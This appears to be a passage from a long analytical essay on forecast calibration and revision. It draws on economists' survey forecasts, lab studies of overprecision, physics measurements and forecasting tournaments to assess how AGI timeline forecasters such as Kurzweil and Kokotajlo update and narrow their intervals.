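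How people react also depends on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people reports of varying reliability about an event whose initial probability was 50%. People reacted too strongly to reports that were less than about 64% reliable and too weakly to more reliable ones. On the curve fitted to their answers, a report that should raise the probability to 52% raises it to about 53%, while one that should raise it to 90% raises it only to about 83%. Small overreactions accumulate. Ten independent favourable reports, each strong enough to raise the probability from 50% to 52% alone, should together raise it to 69%, but someone who overreacted this way to each one would reach 78%.

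Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in betting on more than 20,000 sporting events and in options on the S&P 500 share index. Prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and news about it was weak, and tended to move too little as the outcome approached. AGI forecasters who expect a long wait may therefore overreact to each new benchmark score and then underreact to decisive evidence. A forecaster can make both mistakes within a year, so neither constant revision nor a steady date shows that they are weighing the evidence correctly.

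### Other reasons for an unchanged date

Forecasters may also leave a date alone because revising takes effort. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) found that professionals change their inflation forecasts infrequently and by large amounts. Their model explains this with a fixed cost for each revision and a concern for the consensus. An AI forecaster who has to rerun a model and write a long post might reasonably wait until their belief has moved by a year or more. An unchanged date would then show only that the forecaster's belief has not moved far enough from it to prompt a revision.

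Confirmation bias is a more serious possibility, because it changes what forecasters believe as well as what they publish. *First Impressions Matter*, by Rabin and Schrag, models people who sometimes misread contrary evidence as support for their existing view. Suppose someone believes AGI is near when it is far off. Each new report has a 60% chance of being right, and they misread half of the reports that contradict their view as supporting it. The 40% of reports that are wrong will support their view, and they will misread another 30% as doing so, so 70% will seem to support it. More reports will make them more certain of the wrong answer. Rabin and Schrag show that such a person can become almost certain of a false belief even with unlimited information.

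Confirmation bias can narrow a forecaster's interval around an unchanged date. A forecaster who is only protecting a reputation knows the published date is outdated and might admit it in private, but one with confirmation bias would sincerely report growing confidence.

### Signs that separate commitment from learning

A forecaster who is learning should change their date soon after some identifiable piece of evidence, and by more when the evidence is stronger. Anyone can find a reason for a revision afterwards, so this pattern is most convincing when the forecaster said in advance what would change their mind. Revisions in both directions also suggest learning, because a person protecting an old date has no reason to move it earlier and then later again, though a series of revisions in one direction proves little by itself.

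It is a bad sign when a forecaster changes the definition in a way that happens to keep the date tenable, or keeps the same date after the reasons for it change. Suppose the original argument for a date fails, and the estimate from its replacement is normally distributed around that date with a standard deviation of 10 years. The new estimate then has only an 8% chance of falling within a year of the old one. A forecaster who reports such a match may have been lucky, or may have chosen the new argument because it fitted the date.

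The table applies these signs to Ray Kurzweil, who has kept one date for decades, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who revises often.

| Sign | Kurzweil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Changes follow dated evidence | The published date has not changed since 1999 | Often, though some changes came from arguments or a new model |
| Changes go both ways | No changes | Yes, later during 2025 and earlier in 2026 |
| The definition changed | Described a harder standard for AGI in 2026 | Changed the event in 2020 and the conditions in 2026 |
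| The date stayed while the reasons changed | Partly, since AI advanced without the brain models he expected | No |

Kurzweil's record looks more like commitment. The clearest sign is that he said a computer would probably pass the Turing test before 2029 but declined to change the date. A harder standard for AGI also lets him say in 2026 that it has not arrived yet, which keeps 2029 from seeming too late. In his favour, the hardware half of his original argument held up.

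Kokotajlo shows few signs of protecting an old date, but he may overrate private evidence, as professional forecasters tend to do. His April 2026 revision came partly from his impression of a single AI model. His readers also expect regular updates with reasons, so his reputation may depend on revising his forecast rather than keeping it.

Neither record can isolate the effect of commitment, because nobody knows what Kurzweil would forecast today if he had never published 2029. Researchers could measure the effect directly with an experiment like the one with the peas. They could ask a random half of a group of AI forecasters to publish a date under their own names, then give the whole group the same new evidence. If those who published changed their forecasts less than the rest, and both halves had begun with similar beliefs, commitment would be the likely cause.

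## Whether narrower intervals have been more accurate

Forecasters who narrow their intervals because they have learned something should then make smaller errors. Nobody can check this for AGI yet, but professional economists forecast growth and inflation every quarter, state how uncertain they are, and find out within about two years how large their errors were.

### Economists' stated uncertainty and their later errors

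The organisers of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters ask economists to divide their probability among ranges, such as growth of 1–2% or 2–3%, for the current year and the next. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro, in *A Bayesian Approach to Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*, converted each person's answers from 1982 to 2022 into a smooth distribution. They then tested whether a smaller stated standard deviation went with a smaller error, by estimating *a* and *b* in the equation

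log(size of error) = *a* + *b* × log(stated standard deviation).

If *b* is 1, forecasters who halve their stated standard deviation also halve their typical error, while if *b* is 0, their typical error does not change. The table shows what happens when a forecaster with calibrated 80% intervals halves their width, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Value of *b* | Fall in typical error | Outcomes inside the new "80%" interval |
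|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 13% | 54% |
| 0 | None | 48% |

For output growth, *b* was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero at lead times of more than five quarters, and indistinguishable from one at three quarters or less. For inflation, *b* was somewhat higher at long lead times, between about 0.2 and 0.5, and also rose towards one as the lead time shortened. So a much narrower inflation forecast for next year probably deserves a little more trust than a wide one, but far less than its author claims.

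These figures mix comparisons between people with changes in one person's certainty, and only the second kind is strictly narrowing. *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024), a post by Marco Del Negro on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, separates the two. When a forecaster became more certain about an outcome more than a year away, their errors were no smaller on average. At short lead times, errors shrank in proportion to the forecaster's uncertainty.

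Errors in measuring people's uncertainty could also push *b* towards zero, since nobody observes a forecaster's true distribution. But the same method gives values near one at short lead times, so measurement error could explain the whole difference only if it were much larger for longer forecasts.

### Why lead time matters so much

A likely explanation is that economists making short-range forecasts already know much of the answer. The survey's growth figure compares average output in one year with average output in the year before. It is closely approximated by an average of seven quarterly growth rates, starting with the second quarter of the earlier year and weighted 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. The economists answer after the government has published its first estimate for the previous quarter, so we can calculate what share of the total weight falls on quarters with published estimates.

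| Quarters ahead | When the economist answers | Weight already published | Does more certainty mean smaller errors in growth forecasts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | First quarter of the year before | 0% | No detectable relation |
| 6 | Third quarter of the year before | 6% | No detectable relation |
| 4 | First quarter of the year itself | 38% | The relation is strengthening |
| 3 | Second quarter | 63% | Roughly one for one |
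| 1 | Fourth quarter | 94% | Roughly one for one |

The government revises these early estimates, so the percentages slightly overstate how much the economists know. Still, the relation between certainty and accuracy becomes nearly one for one at about the point where more than half of the outcome is public. If this explanation is right, a lead time of nine months makes narrowing informative only if forecasters can observe part of the outcome and know how much is left.

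Economists narrow their forecasts during that final year. Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024), in *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, followed people in the American and euro-area surveys who had forecast the same year's outcome in all four quarters. In the standard model of learning, each new piece of evidence makes a forecast more precise, so its stated variance should never rise. They could reject this pattern for at most 17% of the American forecasters and 14% of the European ones, depending on how they measured variance and whom they included.

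An earlier study by Sebastiano Manzan concluded that most of these forecasters broke the rule. Clements and colleagues argue that Manzan used the wrong test, because it was designed for revisions to a central estimate, which should average zero, while revisions to a variance should be mostly downward. Their own test has little power when each forecaster supplies only a few sequences, so it may have missed some violations. Because it also doesn't compare the variances with the errors, the regression is more useful evidence here.

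### How much too narrow the intervals were

A forecaster's typical error can grow in proportion to the width of their intervals, as it should, and the forecaster can still be overprecise if every interval is too narrow by the same factor. To check for this, Del Negro and his co-authors divided each squared error by the forecaster's stated variance. This ratio should average 1 if the stated variances are accurate.

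Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024) puts the ratio at two to four for lead times between one and two years, for both growth and inflation. If errors are normally distributed, a forecaster's 80% interval contains the outcome only about 64% of the time at a ratio of two and 48% at a ratio of four. For lead times under one year, the ratio was less than one, so the economists were slightly more accurate than they thought.

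The long-range estimates are imprecise, partly because one recession or price shock affects every forecaster in the same year. The ratio for growth was significantly above one only for forecasts seven and eight quarters ahead. It was never significantly above one for inflation, so the case for overprecision is weaker there.

Inflation forecasts show that forecasters can become more certain at the wrong time. Their average stated uncertainty about next year's inflation fell steadily from 2011 to about 2015. It did not rise dramatically between 2020 and 2022, even though their central estimates rose sharply and their errors grew. By contrast, their uncertainty about economic growth doubled when the pandemic began. *Long-Run Inflation Expectations* (Fisher, Melosi and Rast, 2025) finds that professionals' longer-run inflation expectations also overreact to news and have persistent, predictable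 errors.

In *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024), Sandy Campbell and Don Moore measured overprecision in the same American survey more simply, by counting how often the outcome fell inside the range each economist thought most likely. Over 16,559 forecasts, the economists were 53% confident on average and right 23% of the time. They were not consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. According to *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024), in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal, Campbell and Moore split the data in half and gave priority to results that appeared in both halves.

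This gap is larger than Del Negro's. If each economist's distribution is normal and centred on the chosen range, 53% confidence with 23% accuracy implies errors about 2.5 times as large as the stated spread, while Del Negro's ratio of two to four implies errors 1.4 to 2 times as large. The difference may come from how the economists fill in the form. A simple count treats someone who puts all their probability into one range as perfectly certain, but a method that fits a smooth distribution still gives them some uncertainty.

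The Irish Times reports that in Campbell and Moore's data, economists who were 100% confident were right two thirds of the time, almost three times the overall rate. Many of those forecasts probably came late in the year, when most of the answer was known. A reader could have used the stated confidence to rank the forecasts, but would have lost a lot of money betting at the odds it implied. More experienced economists were right more often, but they were also more confident, so they were no better calibrated.

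Other experts have done no better. In a study of more than 13,300 forecasts of the US stock market by finance executives, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey found that the market's one-year return fell inside the executives' 80% ranges only 36% of the time (Carrier Management, 2013). If the errors were normally distributed, the ranges would have had to be about 2.7 times as wide to contain 80% of the returns. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* reports that fewer than half of the outcomes fell within experts' 75% intervals, and that people without expertise were even more overconfident.

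### Why people leave out their own ignorance

Laboratory experiments can separate these errors from bad luck in the economy, because the experimenters know the answers. They usually find that people's 90% intervals contain the truth only about half the time, but this result depends partly on how the experimenters ask the question. Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin found in 2004 that people are less overconfident when they judge how likely a given interval is to contain the answer than when they produce the interval themselves. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge showed in 2010 that people also give better calibrated answers when they assign probabilities to a complete set of ranges than when they name the two ends of a 90% interval.

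Neither method eliminates overprecision. The Survey of Professional Forecasters already uses ranges, and its economists are still overprecise. Moore and Healy point out that changing the question changes how overprecise people are but does not make them too unsure. A commenter on *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, doubts that any mathematical correction will work consistently but thinks some psychological techniques might help a lot.

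Two early researchers, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa, saw how often their subjects' intervals missed and begged the subjects to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" and admit what they didn't know. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) suggest that people know they are ignorant but don't know how to include their ignorance in a probability.

They asked 960 people about quantities such as commuting times in American cities, divided into five ranges. Half picked the range they thought most common in a city, then gave the chance that a randomly chosen commuter would fall in it. The other half estimated what share of commuters were in the most common range, whichever range that was. The first group should have given lower answers than the second, because people in the first group might have picked the wrong range.

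| Question, averaged over six topics | Participants' answer | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| What share of people are in the most common range? | 42% | 41% |
| What is the chance that a random person is in the range you picked? | 41% | 28% |

On average, people estimated the spread of the population almost perfectly. They then gave nearly the same number for their own pick, as though it could not be wrong.

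Participants who said they were unsure of their pick lowered the probability. But those who were very or extremely sure raised it above the share that others gave for the most common range. This makes no sense, because even if someone knows for certain that 40% of commuters are in a range, the chance of drawing one of them is still 40%. Soll and colleagues conclude that people roughly average the two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them.

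AI forecasters who use simulations can easily make the same mistake. Suppose a model's simulated arrival dates have a standard deviation of 3 years, and the modeller thinks a better model might move all the dates by 4 years, about as much as the AI Futures Project's December 2025 rewrite did. If the two errors are independent, the total standard deviation is the square root of 9 + 16, or 5 years. With normal errors, the 80% interval should be almost 13 years wide, but a forecaster who publishes the simulations' own range will give one less than 8 years wide.

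### When information adds confidence but not accuracy

In two more of these experiments, the width of people's distributions had almost nothing to do with how much they knew. In one, Soll and colleagues told some of the 594 participants the median of each distribution, such as the median household income in Cleveland. Those participants placed their probabilities more accurately but spread them just as widely as the others did, so their calibration improved. In the other, people received a useful hint for the first half of the experiment and did not widen their distributions when they lost it.

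Stuart Oskamp's 1965 paper *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* reported a more worrying pattern. He gave 32 people, including eight practising clinical psychologists, a real patient's history in four instalments. After each one, they answered the same 25 five-option questions about the patient's personality and behaviour and said how confident they were.

| Information read so far | Average confidence | Correct answers |
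|---|---|---|
| First instalment | 33% | 26% |
| First two | 39% | 23% |
| First three | 46% | 28% |
| All four | 53% | 28% |

Random guessing would get 20% of the answers right. The participants began slightly overconfident and ended up nearly twice as confident as they should have been. They also changed fewer answers over time, from about 13 of the 25 after the second instalment to 8 after the fourth. A reader who saw only that their confidence was rising and their revisions were becoming less frequent would have thought they were becoming more accurate.

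The patient's history may have contained little that was relevant to the questions. *Effects of Amount of Information on Judgment Accuracy and Confidence* (2008), by Claire Tsai, Joshua Klayman and Reid Hastie, used a subject with more useful evidence, college football. People who knew the sport predicted game results as they received successive batches of statistics. Their confidence again rose more than their accuracy. Tsai and her co-authors think this happened because people don't allow for how little of a large body of information they can use.

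Soll's participants received one fact that directly showed where the middle of the distribution was, while Oskamp's received pages of biography and had to decide what was relevant. AI forecasters are usually in the same position as Oskamp's participants. A year of benchmark scores, product launches and company reports gives them more detail, but much of it may be of little use in judging what still separates current systems from AGI. How much a forecaster has read since the last update is therefore a poor reason to accept a narrower interval.

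### Error bars in physics

Physicists have also reported intervals that were too narrow, despite their precise instruments and long training in estimating error. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared old measurements with later, more accurate values. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% fell outside their 98% intervals, rather than the expected 2%. In seven other sets, each with 14 to 40 estimates, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

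Henrion and Fischhoff's best-known example is the speed of light. *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) reproduces their chart of measurements from 1875 to 1958, which zigzag toward the modern value. In 1929 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,796 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value, 299,792.458, falls within that range. In 1941 he revised the figure to 299,776, again give or take 4, which is too low by about four times that margin.

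Birge had good reasons for the change, because several measurements made between 1935 and 1941 agreed with one another. They were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. Experimenters tend to look for mistakes when a result disagrees with the accepted value and stop looking once it agrees, so measurements from the same period can cluster around a wrong number even though each laboratory makes its own. The clustering of AI forecasters' dates could arise in the same way if they check their assumptions more carefully when a model gives a surprising year.

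Particle physicists repeatedly announced discoveries that proved false, more often than their calculated probabilities implied, and eventually began demanding much stronger evidence. They now usually announce a discovery only if chance alone would produce a result that extreme less than once in a million times.

### Schedules and costs

Technology forecasts resemble project schedules more than measurements, and people are poor at judging how uncertain schedules are. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, the researchers leading medical trials gave an average chance of 72.2% that their trial would close on time, but only 13.4% did. Their average squared error was 0.52, where 0 is perfect, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

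In *Schedule Estimation and Uncertainty Surrounding the Cone of Uncertainty* (2006), Todd Little examined about a hundred projects at Landmark Graphics, a maker of software for the oil industry. The ratio of actual to estimated time varied almost as widely late in the projects as at the start. Software engineers expect this range to shrink as work proceeds, from early estimates that can be wrong by a factor of four in either direction, a pattern they call the "cone of uncertainty".

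A range can narrow even when the proportional error stays constant, just as survey respondents' ranges can shrink only because their median dates get closer. If a manager's estimate of the remaining time falls from 12 months to 3 and the proportional error stays the same, the range in months becomes a quarter as wide. The narrower range is justified only if completed work has cut the remaining time to 3 months, so a manager who misjudges what is left will also get the range wrong.

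Ryan Wiser and colleagues surveyed experts twice about the future cost of wind power, and the results show how a long-range interval can fare after only a few years. In 2015, 163 experts expected costs to fall by 35–41% by 2050, depending on the type of turbine installation. They saw only a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than about 50%. Costs then dropped much faster than predicted. In 2020, 140 experts in a new survey predicted that costs in 2050 would be about half of what the first survey had predicted.

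Taking the cost at the time of the first survey as 100, the first group expected a cost of about 60 in 2050, and the second group expected about 30. The second group's estimate is a fall of 70%, much larger than the fall to which the first group gave a 10% chance. Nobody knows yet what wind power will cost in 2050, and the two surveys did not question exactly the same people. But if a group is well calibrated, a later group's central estimate should rarely be so far into the tail of its forecast after only five years.

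### Hurricane cones and measured errors

The US National Hurricane Center uses its past errors, rather than its forecasters' feeling of certainty, to set the width of the cone on its storm maps. The cone is formed by circles drawn around the predicted position of the storm's centre at each lead time. Each circle is large enough to contain two thirds of the agency's forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. For Atlantic storms in 2024, the radius was about 41 nautical miles one day ahead and 220 nautical miles five days ahead.

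The hurricane forecast cone narrows only after several seasons of smaller errors, however confident a forecaster feels. It has narrowed repeatedly since 1990, while average track errors have fallen by more than half. Readers can therefore treat a narrower cone as evidence of better forecasting, but they cannot interpret a narrower AI forecast the same way.

The centre used the same circles for every Atlantic storm in 2024, so a cone could not show that one storm was easier to predict than another. The method gives up some sharpness for reliability. The centre can work this way because it issues many forecasts each season and learns within days how far off each one was.

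Feedback also helps forecasters judge their own uncertainty, but only to a limited extent. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* reports on a later study by the same group of finance researchers, who found that executives learned from experience only "somewhat". They widened their ranges after the market fell outside them, but the new ranges were still too narrow. In an experiment described in APS's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, Albert Mannes and Don Moore counteracted overprecision only by exaggerating people's past errors by a factor of 2.5. The main exception is a large geopolitical tournament. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore and Swift, 2017) reports that participants' confidence roughly matched their accuracy over hundreds of questions.

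### What carries over to AI dates

Economists who became more certain about their growth forecasts were not more accurate when forecasting more than a year ahead, although they had decades of past outcomes to study. Most AGI forecasts also look more than a year ahead, and AGI forecasters have no past outcomes to learn from, so it would be surprising if the more certain among them were more accurate.

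A short horizon alone doesn't justify a narrow interval for an AI forecast. In the second quarter of a year, an economist knows that about five eighths of the weight in the annual growth figure is already settled. AI forecasters can measure the length of the tasks a model completes, but they have to guess the length an Automated Coder must be able to handle. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his guess of that length from three years to one in a single update. Watching progress closely does less to justify a narrow interval when forecasters can't tell how much more progress is needed.

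We can use the economists' record to roughly correct Kokotajlo's forecast. In August 2026 his 80% interval for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, a little over three years. If he was as overprecise as economists forecasting one to two years ahead, the interval should have been 1.4 to 2 times as wide, or about 4.5 to 6.5 years. Most of the extra width would have to be on the late side, since an Automated Coder could not arrive before the forecast. This correction may be too small for someone who gets so little feedback. It may also be too large, because some forecasters in any group are well calibrated and Kokotajlo may be one of them.

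AI forecasters could also use the hurricane centre's method, with their own past revisions in place of past errors. A consistent forecaster's variance must be at least as large as the squared movement they expect in their mean date. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved about 1.4 years earlier between January and April 2026, and another 0.6 years by August. The square root of the sum of the squares of these two shifts is about 1.5 years. If he had expected as much movement again, he would have needed a standard deviation of at least 1.5 years. With a normal distribution, that corresponds to an 80% interval of nearly four years, which is slightly wider than the one he gave.

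That shortfall is too small to show that he made a mistake. These are medians rather than means, and his date should move less as it gets closer. In August the group also changed its assumption about government slowdowns, so some of the movement may not reflect news about AI. But anyone who publishes regular updates can run this test before narrowing an interval, without waiting for AGI. Eli Lifland's 43-year interval passes easily, as would almost any interval that wide.

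## What forecasting tournaments show about revised forecasts and about AI

Forecasting tournaments ask the same people about hundreds of mostly unrelated events. This makes it easier to separate skill from luck than it is with economists, who forecast the same few quantities every year and can all be wrong at once because of one recession. The best-documented tournament ran from 2011 to 2015, sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. A university team called the Good Judgment Project won it. The team's volunteers are the people whose probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell, by Augenblick and Rabin's test.

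### Small, frequent revisions

In *Small steps to accuracy* (2020), Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues analysed 515 of these volunteers, all of whom had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. The 481 questions included whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011. The median question stayed open for 81 days. The average volunteer made two forecasts per question, about 20 percentage points apart.

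The tournament used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, it equals twice the square of the probability given to the wrong answer, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Atanasov and colleagues split each person's questions at random into two halves. They measured how the person revised forecasts in one half and how accurate the person was in the other, so a lucky run on a few questions couldn't affect both measurements.

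| How people revised | Number of people | Brier score | Part due to poor calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 164 | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large, frequent changes | 93 | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 94 | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 164 | 0.432 | 0.023 |

Someone who gave 62% to the right answer on every yes-or-no question would score about 0.29, close to the best group. Giving it 54% would produce a score of about 0.42, close to the worst. Better calibration accounts for 15% of the gap between the best and worst groups. The rest comes from discrimination, meaning that people who made small, frequent changes were better at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't.

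Volunteers who more often re-entered the probability they had already given were slightly less accurate. For an otherwise average person, re-entering 37% of the time instead of 1% raised the predicted Brier score from 0.35 to 0.37 (higher is worse). The link disappeared in some versions of the analysis, so when a forecaster publicly reaffirms an old date, as Ray Kurzweil has, that is only a weak reason to doubt the date.

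These habits were very stable. How often people revised in one half of their questions correlated at 0.98 with how often they revised in the other half. The same correlation was 0.79 for the size of their revisions and 0.75 for their accuracy. If revision habits are also linked to accuracy in AGI forecasts, readers could use them to judge forecasters long before anyone can score their dates.

### Why small steps went with accuracy

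Forecasters who revised in small steps were more accurate mainly in their first forecasts. Those whose revisions were one standard deviation smaller than average (about 10 points instead of 20) made first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations more accurate, but their last forecasts were only 0.04 standard deviations more accurate. Forecasters who revised often started out no more accurate than others but improved over time. Each additional standard deviation in revision frequency was associated with last forecasts that were 0.18 standard deviations more accurate.

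Part of this follows from the rule that a consistent forecaster's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. A forecaster who correctly starts at 90% has an uncertainty of 0.09 to remove, compared with 0.25 for one who starts at 50%, so the first should move less even if both respond perfectly to all the news.

Forecasters can't get the same benefit just by making smaller revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final Brier scores up to 4% worse. Revisions 20–30% larger improved the scores by 0.3% on average, and by 0.7% among people who already made small revisions. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

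People can move too much in total and still stop short, so this result is compatible with the finding of excess movement. Suppose the evidence should take a forecaster straight from 50% to 80%, a movement of 0.09. Someone who goes from 50% to 70%, back to 55% and then up to 75% has a movement of about 0.10, yet finishes five points too low. The simulation scored only last forecasts, so it could not detect this wasted movement. When the researchers checked for it separately, only the people who took small steps had moved by about the right amount.

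The tournament's training provides better evidence about causes, because the organisers assigned it at random. An hour of lessons on base rates, combining sources and updating made people's revisions 12% smaller and their forecasts more accurate. Atanasov and colleagues estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the improvement in accuracy (95% interval 9% to 55%). But the organisers did not randomise the size of revisions, and the training may have improved people's first forecasts, which would then have needed less revising.

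### What a small revision means for a date

These results concern changes in probability, and shifting a forecast's dates by the same amount can change a probability slightly or greatly. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027 and a 50% chance by November 2027. If he moved every date one year later, his probability of arrival by November 2027 would fall from 50% to below 10%. The same delay would lower Eli Lifland's probability of arrival by January 2030, his median, from 50% to about 35%, assuming he spreads his probability evenly between his published percentiles.

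Forecasters with narrow intervals must therefore change their probabilities by very large amounts when they move their dates even a year later. If the tournament's results apply to AI, a narrow interval is a sign of accuracy only if the forecast date hardly moves afterwards.

These results may not apply to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that small revisions may not indicate skill in fields such as clinical trials, where a few announcements carry most of the information, and the release of a new AI model can be such an announcement. "Frequent" updating also meant only about three forecasts per question instead of one. Among superforecasters, who averaged five, frequency was not clearly linked to accuracy, so someone who publishes AI forecasts monthly may be little more accurate than someone who publishes them quarterly.

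### When certainty and accuracy rose together

Moore and Swift examined 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made in the first three years of the same tournament. They defined a person's confidence as the probability the person gave to the answer they thought most likely. On average, people were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. In the first month, they were 59.0% confident and right 57.0% of the time. In the last month of the third year, they were 76.4% confident and right 76.1% of the time.

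Confidence and accuracy also rose at about the same rate as each question's closing date approached. Unlike Stuart Oskamp's psychologists, who became much more confident but barely more accurate, these volunteers had good reason to be more certain. Some of their extra accuracy came from the passing of time, because a question about whether something will happen by 30 September usually gets easier with every day that it doesn't happen. People forecasting when AGI will arrive have no closing date to make their question easier.

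The volunteers were worst calibrated when they were most certain. They claimed complete certainty in 7.8% of their forecasts, and 84% of those came true, compared with 90% of the forecasts they made with 95% confidence. Extreme forecasts did especially badly when people made them soon after a question opened. Someone who names a single year for AGI decades ahead is also making an early, extreme forecast.

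Training cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 4.3 percentage points to 2.0 among people who worked alone, and from 2.8 to 0.7 among those in teams. Moore and Swift suspect that regular feedback also helped, but people with three years of practice were no better calibrated than those with one year, which is some evidence against that explanation. People who rated themselves as more expert on a question did not do noticeably better either.

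According to Moore and Swift, the political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier study were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. Their overconfidence was only about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside their own fields, but more than 20 points for long-term forecasts within them, which is the kind most AGI forecasters make.

### Jacob Steinhardt's contest

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well skilled forecasters could predict AI progress. He paid people on the forecasting site Hypermind to predict what the best scores on four AI tests would be in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One test was MATH, a set of competition math problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%.

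The forecasters expected a score of 12.7% on MATH by June 2022, but the result was 50.3%, a level they had not expected until 2025. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. Both results fell outside their 90% intervals, while the results on the other two tests fell inside. On one of those two, a test of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate tampering, progress was slower than they expected.

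Bad luck made the miss on MATH look worse. The record-breaking result came out on the day the forecasts closed, and the error would have been far smaller if it had come out a day later. Hypermind also limited how wide a forecast could be. Even so, a forecaster who had understood how fast language models could improve would have put more probability on high scores.

Steinhardt made his own forecasts for the second year and scored the results in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The June 2023 result for MATH, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the result for MMLU fell at the 66th. The combined forecast on Metaculus did slightly better than his. Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, but on MATH their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still contained the result. Both Hypermind forecasts were narrow, so a reader could not have told from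 their width which one to trust.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that machine learning researchers' calibration improved over these two years while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. It isn't clear that any individual researcher improved. Steinhardt based his low opinion of researchers' first-year forecasting on informal conversations and his own guesses, whereas in the second year researchers wrote down their forecasts and were offered a small reward for accuracy. Researchers who agree to register a forecast may also forecast better than those who don't.

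### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to AI achievements that later occurred.

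| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The AI experts did better than the superforecasters, but they may have been more enthusiastic as well as better informed. Climate experts in the same tournament also expected faster progress in their own field than superforecasters did, and were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters predicted $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate.

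Individually, members of neither group beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen, which favours both rules.

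Revising improved the superforecasters' predictions on the MATH benchmark. In the tournament's first stage, they gave a 5% chance of a score above 55% in 2024, apparently because many had not noticed that a new model had just reached 50%. They raised their forecasts considerably in the final stage, but not by enough.

Steinhardt's second-year review also compares the widths of the two groups' intervals. The 2024 results were not yet known, so he used the August 2023 Metaculus forecast to estimate the probability that the 2024 score would exceed each group's 95th percentile, which should happen 5% of the time.

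| Forecaster | Chance of exceeding the 95th percentile on MATH | Chance of exceeding it on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 25% | 50% |
| AI experts | 15% | 30% |
| Steinhardt | 7% | – |

The AI experts had narrower intervals than the superforecasters and still looked better, because their central estimates were higher. But Steinhardt had almost the same median for MATH as the AI experts, about 80%, and did better because he allowed for scores up to 97.5%, while they stopped at 95%. In these two comparisons, the narrower forecast looked better only when its centre was also better.

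The tournament also tracked how far participants came to agree on when AI would meet four conditions, including passing a two-hour adversarial Turing test. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) gives the final medians and 90% intervals.

| Group | Median date | 90% interval | Change in the spread of members' medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2060 | 2035–2120 | 38% smaller |
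| AI experts | 2046 | 2029–2100 | 35% larger |

The superforecasters converged during the four months while the AI experts drifted apart, but the superforecasters have done worse than the experts on the AI questions scored so far. This is weak evidence, since only nine AI experts answered the question and nobody can score the forecast dates yet. But it does undermine the idea that a group's growing agreement means it is getting closer to the truth.

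The superforecasters' agreement may not have reflected settled views either. They gave a 21% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists. In a survey after the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The second question used a more demanding definition, but the gap is large for people who had spent months discussing the subject.

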